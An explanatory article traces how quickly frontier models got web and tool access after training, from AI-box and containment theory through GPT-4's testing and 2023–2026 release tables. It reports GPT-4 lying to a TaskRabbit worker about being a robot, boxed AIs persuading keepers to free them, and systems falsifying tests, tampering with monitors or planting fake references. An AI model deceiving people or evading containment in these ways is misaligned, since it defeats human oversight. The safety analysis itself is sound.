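# From the end of training to internet and tool access: how the interval closed for frontier AI models

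## What the interval is and why a quarantine was expected

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind make them by training very large neural networks on text, images and computer code. By itself, a trained model only takes in this kind of material and produces more of it. It reaches the outside world when someone connects its output to other software, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The developer decides whether to make that connection. The interval is the time between the end of training and the first such connection, and the practical question is when a trained model may be given access to the internet.

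Writers on the dangers of advanced AI long discussed the idea that developers would keep a new system cut off from the outside world, study it, and connect it only once they were satisfied that it was safe. The interval between the end of training and internet or tool access would then serve as a quarantine phase. Today, however, most frontier models have web search and code tools on the day of their release, and many use tools while they are still in training. Whether a quarantine phase has disappeared depends on what one measures and on what the theorists of isolation proposed.

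### Training, snapshots and tools

Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, an algorithm runs the model over an enormous amount of text and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of text. Post-training covers every later change to the weights. Developers may fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts it according to a score. In RL with tools, the tasks involve a browser, a code interpreter or other software, so a model can be operating software well before its training is finished.

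Engineers also save copies of the weights during training. Each copy, called a snapshot or checkpoint, is a working model that staff can question, test or use while training continues.

A search tool sends the model's query to a search engine and returns the results. A browsing tool opens pages and follows links. Code execution lets the model write and run programs, usually inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what the model's actions can reach. Computer use gives the model a screen, a pointer and a keyboard. Any of these tools can run with live internet access, meaning a connection to real websites, or on a stored or simulated copy of the web. For quarantine, that difference matters more than which tool the model has. A model with a coding tool is still offline if its sandbox has no network connection, but an open connection gives it much of what a human programmer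 has.

It also matters whether a model only reads the web, which leaves sites unchanged, or also acts on it by submitting forms, buying tickets or editing articles. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024) describes tests of web agents on live sites. The agents could generate harmful actions, and the researchers were worried about operations such as financial transactions and application forms. They therefore checked by hand that each action was safe before it went ahead, which is a strong but slow safeguard.

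The line between reading and acting is not sharp, however. A search query sends text written by the model to someone else's server, and fetching a page can change something on a carelessly built site. "Read-only" describes what the developer intends a connection to do, and a sufficiently capable system might be able to use it for more than that.

### Four dates

Four dates, each counted in days from the end of training, describe how quickly a model reached the world.

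- First tool use in training is the day on which the model, or an earlier snapshot of it, begins to work with tools during RL. It can fall before the end of training, in which case the count is negative.
- First agentic use by staff is the day on which the developer's own employees let the model carry out tasks over many steps with tools and little human input. This is a form of internal deployment, and it puts the company's code and computers within the model's reach before anyone else's.
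- First access for outside testers is the day on which another organisation can begin to evaluate the model. Such testers include the research groups METR and Apollo Research, and government institutes.
- General release with tools is the day on which any customer can use the model together with its tools. A limited release, to selected organisations or vetted users, may come earlier.

All four counts start at the end of training, which means the developer's last change to the weights before release. This date is the hardest to find. Developers rarely publish it, and some who say that a model "finished training" mean that pretraining was over, with months of post-training still to come.

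Snapshots make matters worse. Take an invented model with the following calendar.

| Event | Date | Days from end of pretraining | Days from end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining ends | 1 March | 0 | −65 |
| RL with tools begins | 10 March | 9 | −56 |
| Staff begin agentic use of a snapshot | 1 April | 31 | −34 |
| Outside testers receive a later snapshot | 20 April | 50 | −15 |
| Developer makes the last change to the weights | 5 May | 65 | 0 |
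| General release with tools | 15 May | 75 | 10 |

The length of the interval depends on when the count starts. The developer of this model could truthfully say that more than ten weeks passed between training and release. A critic could also truthfully say that the finished model existed for ten days before release, and that staff had been running it as an agent for a month before it was finished.

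A second problem is that the outside testers did not examine the final model. They received a snapshot on 20 April, but the weights that customers got kept changing until 5 May. The testers' findings apply to the released model only to the extent that the last fifteen days of training left the relevant behaviour unchanged. A strict quarantine would avoid this problem because the model tested would be the one that goes online, but the developer would have to stop training and wait.

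### The sealed box

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, described the quarantine idea in 2002 in order to argue against it. His account of what he called the AI-box experiment opens with a dialogue in which one speaker proposes keeping an AI in sealed hardware whose only communication channel is to its original programmers. The speaker adds, "That way it couldn't get out until we were convinced it was safe." The proposal sets a condition for ending the isolation but no fixed duration. The other speaker concedes that this might work for an AI less intelligent than a human, but argues that one that thought faster and better than its keepers would persuade them to let it out, however good the hardware.

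To test the point, Yudkowsky twice played the AI in a private text chat of at least two hours, with a volunteer playing a gatekeeper who could refuse every request. He would pay the volunteer for keeping the AI in, $10 in March 2002 and $20 that July. Both gatekeepers let him out. Nobody else knows how he did it, because the rules forbid both parties to reveal anything except the outcome.

Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and with two volunteers, no transcripts and a human playing the AI, they can hardly be more than that. They are still some evidence against the claim he set out to test, that a keeper who cannot imagine letting the AI out can be confident of keeping it in. The results have no bearing on networks or software, but one detail of his rules is relevant to web access. Among the concessions that a real AI "could obviously use to get loose", he lists an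 input-only internet connection, which can only send requests for pages. In 2002, then, Yudkowsky already considered read-only browsing enough for a superhuman system to escape.

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) treated the isolated system as a serious design and looked for ways to control it. They studied the Oracle AI, which acts in the world only by answering questions. They concluded that an Oracle might be safer than an unrestricted system, but that it would still be potentially dangerous and that even this narrow approach posed considerable challenges. An answer is useless unless somebody acts on it, so isolating the system does not prevent the harm that a bad or manipulative answer could cause. An Oracle also differs from a model in quarantine because its isolation is meant to be permanent.

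The closest thing to a working plan for a quarantine came five years later. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system comparable to a human being at most cognitive tasks. They used "containment" for the barriers that would stop an unsafe AGI from falsifying its tests, tampering with the monitoring, acquiring resources or breaking into computers on the internet. They did not expect the barriers to hold forever, and agreed with the sceptics that containment "is not a long-term solution for AI safety". Containment would allow testing while researchers worked on more robust properties. These included value learning, in which the system learns what people value and furthers it, and corrigibility, in which the system helps its makers find and fix its faults, or at least does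 not resist them. An AGI with both properties would not need containment, but developers were very unlikely to get them right at the first attempt and would need a safe place to test the system until they did.

Babcock and colleagues considered whether it would be enough to disconnect a system physically from the network (airgapping), which is possible in the laboratory tests they had in mind. They concluded that disconnection does nothing to protect the integrity of the tests, the monitoring systems or the hardware. If a system can mislead its examiners, it will pass its quarantine and go online with their approval.

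They also considered software barriers inadequate, because they found critical vulnerabilities from the previous two years in every major sandboxing and virtualisation product they examined. They proposed layering several dissimilar barriers, so that one flaw would not open the whole container, and adding tripwires, which are monitors that shut the system down at signs of trouble. They expected human weakness to be a problem here too. Developers might ignore or disable a tripwire that seemed to raise false alarms, and researchers might break an essential security measure to get around an inconvenience.

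Babcock and colleagues then graded containment by the burden it imposes. Heavy containment should hold even a superintelligence. It might restrict the output to a handful of yes-or-no answers, or put the data centre in a very inaccessible place. Medium containment adds a modest burden, such as extra real-time supervision or specialised hardware. Light containment, which consists of firewalls, virtual machines and ordinary sandboxes, is whatever researchers will tolerate while they believe that their project falls well short of human ability. They thought heavy measures would probably be ruled out in a competitive field, because anyone who applied them would fall behind.

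So the most practical of the early texts already predicted why a strict quarantine would not happen, and it also gave a good reason for a mild one. The three wrote that light containment matters particularly to groups that have no AGI and only need to ensure that a system does not escape before they notice a breakthrough. Developers learn what a new model can do by testing it. If they connect it before testing it, they are assuming they already know what it can do.

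They also assumed that researchers control all the information the contained system learns from, and they suggested withholding sensitive material, such as books on psychology or the manuals for the software it runs on. That assumption no longer fits language models, because pretraining on web text supplies a good deal of this material, along with a lot of other information about people, before any quarantine after training could begin.

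### What a boxed system is worth

Theorists who wrote about boxing AI mostly asked whether the confinement would work, but the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, asked whether anyone would want a confined AI. Gwern was answering a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, that advanced AI should resemble Google Maps. Such a "tool AI" works out the options and displays them for a person to decide what to do, whereas an "agent AI" works out the best action and carries it out. Karnofsky thought that a tool could be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent.

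Gwern made two arguments against this, the simpler of which is economic. If human review takes up a fraction *h* of the time a task needs, even an infinitely fast machine can speed up the task by at most a factor of 1/*h*. If a human overseer accounts for half of a trading system's delay, for example, a faster machine can at most double the system's speed. The better the machine, the more performance is lost by keeping the human, and competitors who drop the human will win. Gwern conceded that regulation or fear of rare disasters may slow this down, but the pressure to remove the human remains.

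The other argument is that agents are better than tools at finding answers as well as at acting on them, because they can choose which data to look at, how long to compute, and when to call on outside software, a database or the internet. Gwern added what the essay calls a trivial proof. An agent can always decline to act, and then it is a tool, so it can match any tool where action does not help and beat it where action does. As the essay states, this holds only if the agent has had enough data to learn when to refrain. Much of what people worry about falls under that condition.

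A reasonable reply is that most of a language model's ability comes from prediction on a fixed body of text and that agency adds comparatively little. If so, there would be plenty to study in a model before it had any tools. The commercial half of Gwern's case has held up better. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It*, makes the same observation that the laboratories are trying to make AIs agentic because their users want it.

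However, the essay is a weaker argument against quarantine than it seems, because Gwern was arguing against permanent confinement. A temporary quarantine costs a company some weeks of sales, which it might accept. Still, each added week means more lost sales, so the interval will tend to shrink unless some rule protects it. The essay also has a consequence for testing. If tools make a system more capable, evaluating the model without them will underestimate the product that is sold. Testers would have to allow tools during the quarantine, presumably with a simulated internet, or else examine a weaker system than the one they are supposed to clear for release.

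### WebGPT on the live web

OpenAI soon had to consider these matters for a system it had built. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) describes a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 that answers questions by browsing the web. At each step the model receives a written summary of its situation, including the question and the text of the current page, and must respond with one command from a short list. It can search Bing, follow a link, find a phrase on the page, scroll, go back, quote a passage or stop. The software treats anything else as an invalid action and ignores it. When the browsing ends, the model writes an answer from the passages it has quoted.

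GPT-3 could not produce these commands in the right format, so the team collected about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser and trained the model to imitate them. They also collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers and used most of them to train a second model to score answers. The best system produced 64 answers to each question and submitted the one with the highest score. Human judges preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. On a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, every WebGPT model gave truthful answers more often than every GPT-3 model. This fits Gwern's prediction, but the comparison does not separate the effect of browsing from that of the extra training.

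WebGPT also shows that the interval depends on which training run it is measured from. OpenAI had finished pretraining GPT-3 by the time it described the model in 2020, and live web access came later, with a new project. But WebGPT used the live web both during its own training and in use, so access came before the end of that training.

Nakano and colleagues warned that if WebGPT had access to web forms, it could edit a Wikipedia article to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer. Even if no human demonstrator had done this, RL would probably reinforce it if the model stumbled on the trick and scored well. They nevertheless considered the risk from real-world side effects very low. The environment allowed the model only to send Bing queries and follow existing links, so it could not edit pages directly. A capable enough system could widen its own privileges, but WebGPT seemed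 far below the ability required.

Both reasons were sound for that system, but the command list protects only while it stays short, and the argument from the model's weakness stops holding as models improve. The team recognised this. They wrote that "as the capabilities of models increase, so should the burden of proof" for the safety of giving them web access, "even at train time", and suggested tripwire tests to catch exploitative behaviour early.

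Those last words about training matter for the idea of a quarantine, because a quarantine begins when training ends. If a model picks up a dangerous habit while learning on the live web, isolating it afterwards might still reveal the habit but comes too late to prevent harm done during training. WebGPT's narrow interface also doesn't settle the disagreement with Yudkowsky over read-only access, since he had a superhuman system in mind and Nakano and colleagues had GPT-3. They could all agree that the same connection is harmless for GPT-3 and dangerous for a superhuman system, but none of them supplied a way to tell when a model has become capable enough to make the connection dangerous.

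Commentators on AI safety argued over the project. Some regarded keeping a model off the internet as the most basic precaution, and saw a leading laboratory ignoring it. Others replied that the restriction adds little protection, because a system able to do serious harm through a browser could probably do it by other routes. They thought it better to discover the failures of weak models early, while those failures did little harm.

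### Whether anyone promised it

The critics of WebGPT wrote as if a laboratory had broken a rule, but it is harder to find a laboratory that had adopted that rule. The clearest early statement by a future head of a laboratory is a suggestion to governments. In 2015, before OpenAI was founded, Sam Altman called for regulation of superhuman machine intelligence in two posts, available together as *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*. He proposed that, beyond a certain point, the rules could require that development "happen only on airgapped computers". This would have been stricter than a quarantine after training, because it would also have covered training.

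Altman was not very optimistic that such safeguards would work for anything except accidental errors, because humans would always be the weak link, and he referred readers to the AI-box thought experiments. He still thought the safeguards were worth trying. He thanked Karnofsky and Dario Amodei, later the head of Anthropic, among others, for reading drafts. Reading a draft is not an endorsement, but it shows that people who went on to run laboratories were familiar with the idea. The proposal did not commit them to anything. Altman addressed it to legislators and applied it to a kind of system that he thought was probably still decades away.

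OpenAI's later statements don't promise a quarantine either. In 2022 the company wrote that language models would not need unrestricted access to the internet to help with alignment research, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. This statement covers only what that research requires, so OpenAI could connect its models to the internet without contradicting it, though some readers took it for a plan to keep such models offline. The principle in the WebGPT paper goes further, since it would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to connect a more capable model. But the researchers specified no level of capability, no test that a model must pass and no minimum period of isolation.

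None of these texts shows a lab promising to quarantine a model. The expectation grew among theorists, who mostly doubted that isolation would be enough, and among commentators, who tended to treat it as the least a careful developer would do. If any company did make such a commitment, it should appear in the formal safety frameworks that developers began to publish in 2023.

Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called AI agents a "practice run" for AGI and said the next wave of them would serve as a stress test of society before far more powerful systems arrive. He expects people to learn much about a system from its public use, whereas the older view was that they would learn about it before release. His approach is defensible as long as the early failures are small.

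A company may have quarantined its models in practice without ever promising to. But months offline are poor evidence of a quarantine by themselves, because a model may stay off the web simply because its developer has not built a browser for it yet. To count as a quarantine, the interval would need to include a real separation from the outside world and an examination that could have kept the model isolated. This standard applies to cases such as GPT-4, which OpenAI tested for months before customers could use it with the web.

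## GPT-4: the months between training and web access

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, on 14 March 2023. The *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's report on the model's risks and safeguards, states that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. In the roughly seven months between, outside experts tested the model and OpenAI retrained it. This is the best-documented early case of a long interval, but it doesn't look much like a quarantine, because Microsoft put a version of GPT-4 into its search engine, Bing, before OpenAI released the model.

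### The calendar in days

OpenAI named only the month in which training finished, so each count from the end of training is a range of 30 days. The lower figure in the table assumes that training finished on 31 August 2022. The release on 14 March 2023 would then have come 195 days later (30 + 31 + 30 + 31 + 31 + 28 + 14). The higher figure adds 30 days, for training that finished on 1 August.

| Event | Date | Days if training finished on 31 August | Days if it finished on 1 August |
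|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft launches the new Bing, with chat and web search | 7 February 2023 | 153 + 7 = 160 | 190 |
| OpenAI releases GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 181 + 14 = 195 | 225 |
| OpenAI gives the first ChatGPT users browsing and code execution | 23 March 2023 | 181 + 23 = 204 | 234 |
| OpenAI begins to extend browsing to all paying users | 12 May 2023 | 242 + 12 = 254 | 284 |
| OpenAI disables browsing | 3 July 2023 | 303 + 3 = 306 | 336 |
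| OpenAI restores browsing | about three months later | roughly 395 | roughly 425 |

OpenAI also wrote that it had been working on the model and its deployment plan "since early August", so the true figures are probably near the higher end. Bing came 35 days before GPT-4's release, and browsing in ChatGPT came nine days after it.

### Six months of work and a shorter wait

Only pretraining finished in August. Ryan Lowe, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team, told Fortune that the company then spent about six months fine-tuning the model to make it safer and easier to use (Kahn, 2023). The weights kept changing during that time.

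The interval is much shorter when counted from the last change to the weights. OpenAI did not give that date in the system card, but other details there narrow the range. The company trained GPT-4 partly on ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so GPT-4 was still in training after that day. OpenAI's staff tested the version they were about to launch on 10 March 2023, so it existed by then. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, at least four days but less than 104 days after the last change to its weights.

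The "six months" in OpenAI's announcements is a third figure, for how long the company worked on alignment and safety. In its release post, OpenAI wrote that it had spent "6 months iteratively aligning GPT‑4". Counting back six months from the release gives 14 September 2022. That is 181 days, 14 to 44 fewer than had passed since pretraining ended. The system card gives the same figure for "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration", and a footnote adds that some safety work, such as tests of earlier checkpoints, had begun sooner. On the commentary page *GPT-4*, on the website LifeArchitect, the same sentence appears with "eight months", which fits only if August and March both count as whole months. Six months is a round number for work with no exact start or end, not a measure of how long the finished model was kept in isolation.

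OpenAI's reasons for taking six months also had little to do with isolation. One reason it gave was "acceleration risk", the danger that a release would set off a race in which developers lower their safety standards. Guarding against that risk requires a company to keep the model off the market, but the company can still connect it to the internet and tools in the meantime. OpenAI asked expert forecasters how to reduce the risk, and their suggestions included delaying the release by another six months, but the company did not wait that long.

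### Outside experts and retraining

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and eventually engaged more than 50, from fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, law and education. They mainly did red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its flaws. They worked with GPT-4-early, a version that followed instructions but had few safety measures, and later with predecessors of the version OpenAI launched.

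Testers who asked both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines about weapons proliferation completed their research faster with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours. But its longer answers were more likely to contain errors, and many were too vague to use.

OpenAI used the findings in further training. Its contractors wrote example answers and ranked GPT-4's answers, and the company trained a second model on the rankings to predict which answers people would prefer. It then used reinforcement learning to train GPT-4 to give answers that the second model scored highly. For refusals, OpenAI also had a copy of GPT-4 classify each answer against a written set of rules, and used the classifications to reward GPT-4 for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing harmless ones. OpenAI added the red teamers' prompts to the training data and, after their work on dangerous chemicals, collected more data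 to teach the model to refuse requests for synthesis instructions.

By OpenAI's measurements, the launched model complied with requests for disallowed content 82% less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. It produced toxic language in response to about 0.73% of a standard set of prompts designed to elicit it, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI still called its models "quite brittle" after this kind of training. The improvement is real, but these figures measure only what the model writes in answer to a prompt, not how it behaves when it can use a browser or a server.

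### The Alignment Research Center's test

ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), examined whether GPT-4 could replicate autonomously, that is, earn money, copy itself to new servers and keep itself running without human help. The team later became METR.

ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step in writing, and delegate work to copies of itself. The program ran on a cloud computing service and had a small amount of money and an account for a language model. The tasks included setting up an open-source language model on a new server, making high-level plans, and hiring people through services such as TaskRabbit, where customers pay workers for small jobs.

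GPT-4 had no browser, so a researcher operated one for it. According to ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, the model wrote commands to open a page, click or type, and the researcher carried them out on the real website and reported back in text. Beth Barnes, who led the team, said in the interview *Crash Testing GPT-4* (2023) that they did this because she knew other people were working on browsing tools and was fairly confident that the ability was "around the corner". ChatGPT could browse the web by the time of the interview.

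This was a sensible way to test GPT-4, since it simulated tools that future users would have. ARC sometimes also let people correct the model's mistakes to see whether it would then succeed. But the method meant that an unreleased GPT-4 acted on live websites, through a researcher who carried out its commands. The researcher could have refused a command, which is a stronger safeguard than WebGPT's short list of permitted actions, though it depends on the researcher noticing what a command will do.

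In a famous episode from the test, GPT-4 engaged a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model reasoned that it should not reveal this and replied that it had a vision impairment. The system card's account ends with the worker supplying the result, which makes the attempt sound successful. According to the fuller account from ARC Evals, the researchers' instructions had told the model to hire a human, a researcher rewrote one of its reasoning steps when it got stuck, and the puzzle had expired by the time the model had the worker's last solution. The model came up with the lie itself but not most of the plan, so the episode is better evidence of a willingness to deceive than of an ability to operate alone.

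ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at autonomous replication. But it could not fine-tune them, and it never had the final version, which could take in longer texts and in some cases solved problems better. When OpenAI released the model, it acknowledged that ARC would need to fine-tune and test the final version before anyone could reliably judge these abilities in it.

Another red teamer gave GPT-4 more direct access, with web search, scientific literature search, a chemical database, a synthesis planner and a tool that checked whether a supplier sold a compound. Starting from a harmless leukaemia drug, the model used these tools to find related compounds that were for sale. The red teamer ordered one, and it arrived. OpenAI warned that someone could use the same method to look for alternatives to dangerous compounds.

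### Bing before GPT-4

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner, also had early access. Microsoft (2023) wrote that it had worked with GPT-4 for months before the public release to build it into its own products. On 7 February 2023 it showed nearly 100 journalists and analysts a version of Bing that combined search with a chatbot, according to *4 key takeaways after using Microsoft's OpenAI-powered search* (Oreskovic, 2023). Microsoft did not name the model at first. Five weeks later, on the day of GPT-4's release, it confirmed that everyone who had used the Bing preview had been using an early version of GPT-4, according to GeekWire.

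An even earlier test took place in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing there in 2022 without the approval of the two companies' joint safety board (Roose, 2024). He said some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4. Microsoft's spokesman denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model, but after the article was published he confirmed that Bing had run a small test that "mixed in results from an early version" of what became GPT-4. The board had not reviewed the test beforehand but approved it later. Since the test took place in 2022, it came at most 152 days after pretraining ended (1 August to 31 December) and at least 73 days before the release.

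The check that failed was the companies' Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft described it as a joint body, with processes dating from 2021, that reviews models above certain capability thresholds before their first release. In India, the model reached users before any such review. Kokotajlo added that the board learned of the test through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop the wider launch.

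The New Yorker reported in 2026 that OpenAI had advised against the Indian test, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. The Wall Street Journal had reported in 2023 that OpenAI also warned Microsoft about building a Bing chatbot on the unreleased model, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. If both reports are right, OpenAI saw the risk but could not or did not stop Microsoft.

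The strange behaviour became public after the February launch, when the chatbot argued with users and unsettled several journalists. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". This is a fair argument for testing in the open, but Fortune (2023) found that a user in India had complained of hostile replies months earlier. It is uncertain whether GPT-4 wrote those replies, because Microsoft admitted only to mixing in some of the model's results. Either way, Microsoft had received a warning from outside the lab before it launched the product widely.

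### Offline or merely unreleased

A quarantine requires separation and a real examination, and GPT-4 clearly lacked separation. The work of ARC and the chemistry tester could count as part of the examination, since a quarantine ward also has doctors in it. That is reasonable for ARC, whose researcher stood between the model and the web. But the people in India who were using a search engine were not examiners, and neither were the Bing users of February 2023, who were customers Microsoft had not told they were trying out GPT-4.

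Bing's connection to the web was narrow. Microsoft described a product that summarises search results and chats about them, which is far from free use of a browser. The model was also an early version of GPT-4. It had presumably been through less of OpenAI's safety training than the version released in March, which makes the order of events look worse, because the less finished model got web access first.

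The examination is harder to judge. OpenAI learned from it and changed the model as a result, but did not specify in the system card what findings would have stopped the release. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Kahn that the safeguards, the usage rules, the monitoring and the model's better scores together "made us feel that it is appropriate to proceed". He was describing a judgement, and outsiders cannot tell how bad the findings would have had to be for OpenAI to decide otherwise.

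The general public waited seven months after training for GPT-4, but the model had internet access for at least part of that time. OpenAI said in its release post that its staff had also used GPT-4 before the release for customer support, sales, content moderation and programming. It did not say when this use began or whether any of it was agentic. Barnes thought that deployment inside a laboratory or to early customers "could be almost as risky as deployment to everyone".

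### Plugins and the browser

When OpenAI released GPT-4, the model could not search the web or run code in ChatGPT. A small group of users from a waiting list gained access to these abilities on 23 March 2023. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) announced add-ons that connect the chatbot to other software. OpenAI supplied a web browser and a code interpreter, and companies such as Expedia, Instacart and Zapier supplied the rest.

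OpenAI wrote in the announcement that connecting language models to tools brings "significant new risks", including harmful or unintended actions by the model and greater power for people who want to defraud or abuse others. Its red teamers had found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent and spam emails, bypass safety restrictions or misuse the information they received. The plugins could also carry out prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions contained in text it reads. OpenAI had also warned in the system card, published nine days earlier, that people seeking weapons might benefit from combining GPT-4 with internet browsing, and that the model could help to identify private individuals when it had outside data. The company recommended testing powerful systems together with the tools and organisations around them.

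OpenAI's precautions differed from tool to tool. The browser could only request pages, much like WebGPT's, and could not submit forms. OpenAI said this "reduces (but does not eliminate)" some of the risks. The browser also ran separately from the company's other systems and limited how much traffic it sent to websites. The code interpreter ran in a sandbox with no internet access. OpenAI admitted this made it less useful but called it "the right initial tradeoff". Plugins from other companies let the model take actions online, such as booking a flight or ordering food, at the user's request.

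The theorists had wanted to isolate the whole model, but OpenAI withheld network access only from the code that GPT-4 wrote and let the model read the web through another channel. This precaution makes sense if the worry is a program with unintended side effects. It would do much less against a model that was trying to get out, since such a model could use whichever channel was open.

On 12 May, 50 days after the first users got access, OpenAI began offering browsing and more than 70 plugins to all ChatGPT Plus subscribers, according to Digital Trends' *These 2 new ChatGPT features are about to change everything* (2023). On 3 July, it disabled browsing. In a notice quoted by CMSWire, OpenAI explained that the tool could sometimes display content "in ways we don't want", for instance by reproducing the full text of a page when a user asked for it, and that it wanted "to do right by content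 owners". Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT Browse with Bing returns after being disabled 3 months ago* connects the problem with articles behind paywalls.

The browser had been available to its first users for 102 days when OpenAI turned it off, and it stayed off for about as long. This showed that OpenAI could withdraw web access from a widely used model at short notice and for months. In its notice, OpenAI gave the interests of publishers as the reason and mentioned none of the dangers it had listed in March.

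## When each laboratory's models got tools, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI began offering all its paying users browsing 59 days after it released GPT-4, and code execution 114 days after. Its newest models have both on the day of release. So do Anthropic's and Google's, though those companies reached that point differently. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave its first model live data from the start. Some new models, however, had fewer tools at release than the models they followed.

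### Release dates and lags

The table shows when ordinary customers could first use each model and when the developer first offered them each tool with it. The number in brackets is the lag in days after release. Most of the OpenAI dates come from its *ChatGPT release notes* for the chatbot and its *Changelog* for the API, the interface outside programmers use to build on its models. Most of the others come from the developers' launch announcements. None of these developers published the date of its last change to the weights, so the second column gives the cutoff date for each model's knowledge or training data, where there is one.

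| Model | End of training | General release | Web search | Code execution | Computer control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 | Undisclosed | 4 Mar 2024 | None at release | None at release | None at release |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October version | Undisclosed | 22 Oct 2024 | 7 May 2025 (197) | 24 Oct 2024 (2) | Same day (0) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Undisclosed; data to Oct 2024 | 24 Feb 2025 | 20 Mar 2025 (24) | Same day (0) | Same day (0) |
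| Claude 4 | Undisclosed; data to Mar 2025 | 22 May 2025 | Same day (0) | Same day (0) | Same day (0) |
| Claude Fable 5 | Undisclosed | 9 June 2026 | By 4 Aug 2026 (at most 56) | By 4 Aug 2026 (at most 56) | By 3 Sept 2026 (at most 86) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Undisclosed; data to May 2026 | 24 July 2026 | By 4 Aug 2026 (at most 11) | By 4 Aug 2026 (at most 11) | By 3 Sept 2026 (at most 41) |
| o1-preview | Undisclosed | 12 Sept 2024 | None at release | 18 Mar 2025, in its successor o1 (187) | None at release |
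| o3 | Undisclosed | 16 Apr 2025 | Same day (0) | Same day (0) | 23 May 2025 (37) |
| GPT-5 | Undisclosed | 7 Aug 2025 | Same day (0) | Same day (0) | 5 Mar 2026, in its successor GPT-5.4 (210) |
| GPT-6 Astra | Undisclosed; data to 30 Apr 2026 | 4 Sept 2026 | Same day (0) | Same day (0) | Same day (0) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Undisclosed | 6 Dec 2023 | Same day (0) | None announced | None at release |
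| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Undisclosed | 11 Dec 2024, experimental | Same day (0) | Same day (0) | Selected testers only |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Undisclosed | 25 Mar 2025, experimental | Same day (0) | Same day (0) | 7 Oct 2025, in a separate version (196) |
| Grok-1 | Undisclosed | Nov 2023, early access | Same day, posts from X (0) | None at release | None at release |
| Grok 4 | Undisclosed | 9 July 2025 | Same day (0) | Same day (0) | None at release |
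| DeepSeek-R1 | Undisclosed | 20 Jan 2025 | Same day (0) | Supplied by the user (0) | Supplied by the user (0) |
| Kimi K2 | Undisclosed | 11 July 2025 | Supplied by the user (0) | Supplied by the user (0) | Supplied by the user (0) |

The figures for Fable 5 and Opus 5 are upper limits. In *llm-anthropic 0.26*, Willison (2026) announced on 4 August 2026 a program that offered both models along with Anthropic's own search, page-fetching and code execution tools. By 3 September OpenAI had tested both models with Anthropic's computer control tool to compare them with GPT-6 Astra. The true lags are probably zero, because Anthropic had been selling these tools for a year or more and only had to let the new models use them.

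A model cannot finish training before its newest training data exists, so the date of that data limits how long the interval between the end of training and release can have been. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude 4, the training data included public web pages as of March 2025. That interval was therefore at most 82 days for Claude 4, from 1 March to 22 May. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives May 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of Opus 5, which makes its maximum 84 days. For Astra the maximum is 126 days, from 30 April to the first limited release on 3 September.

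These upper bounds may be far too high. GPT-4's knowledge mostly ended about eleven months before its pretraining did, so the same method would have overstated its gap by about eleven months. The real gap for recent models could be a few weeks or less.

Much of the testing now takes place during training, so a short gap doesn't mean that a company did little testing. Anthropic evaluated several snapshots of each Claude 4 model, including versions without safety training, as well as the final release candidates. Some snapshots did better on biological and chemical weapons tests and others on computer security or autonomy, so Anthropic included the scores achieved by any snapshot in the report it used to decide on safeguards. This is cautious, because an ability shown by an earlier snapshot stays in the report even if a late change to the weights masks it. Only the tests of the release candidates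 could find an ability that first appeared in the last days of training.

### Claude's wait for web search

Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, could not search the web until 20 March 2025, when Anthropic announced the feature in *Claude can now search the web* (2025). Claude 3 had come out more than a year earlier, but the first model to use the feature was Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Willison, *Claude can now search the web*, 2025), which Anthropic had released only the month before.

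| Counted from | Until | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3, 4 March 2024 | Search for paying users in the United States, 20 March 2025 | 381 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February 2025 | Search for paying users in the United States, 20 March 2025 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February 2025 | Search on all paid plans worldwide, 2 May 2025 | 67 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February 2025 | Search on all plans worldwide, 27 May 2025 | 92 |

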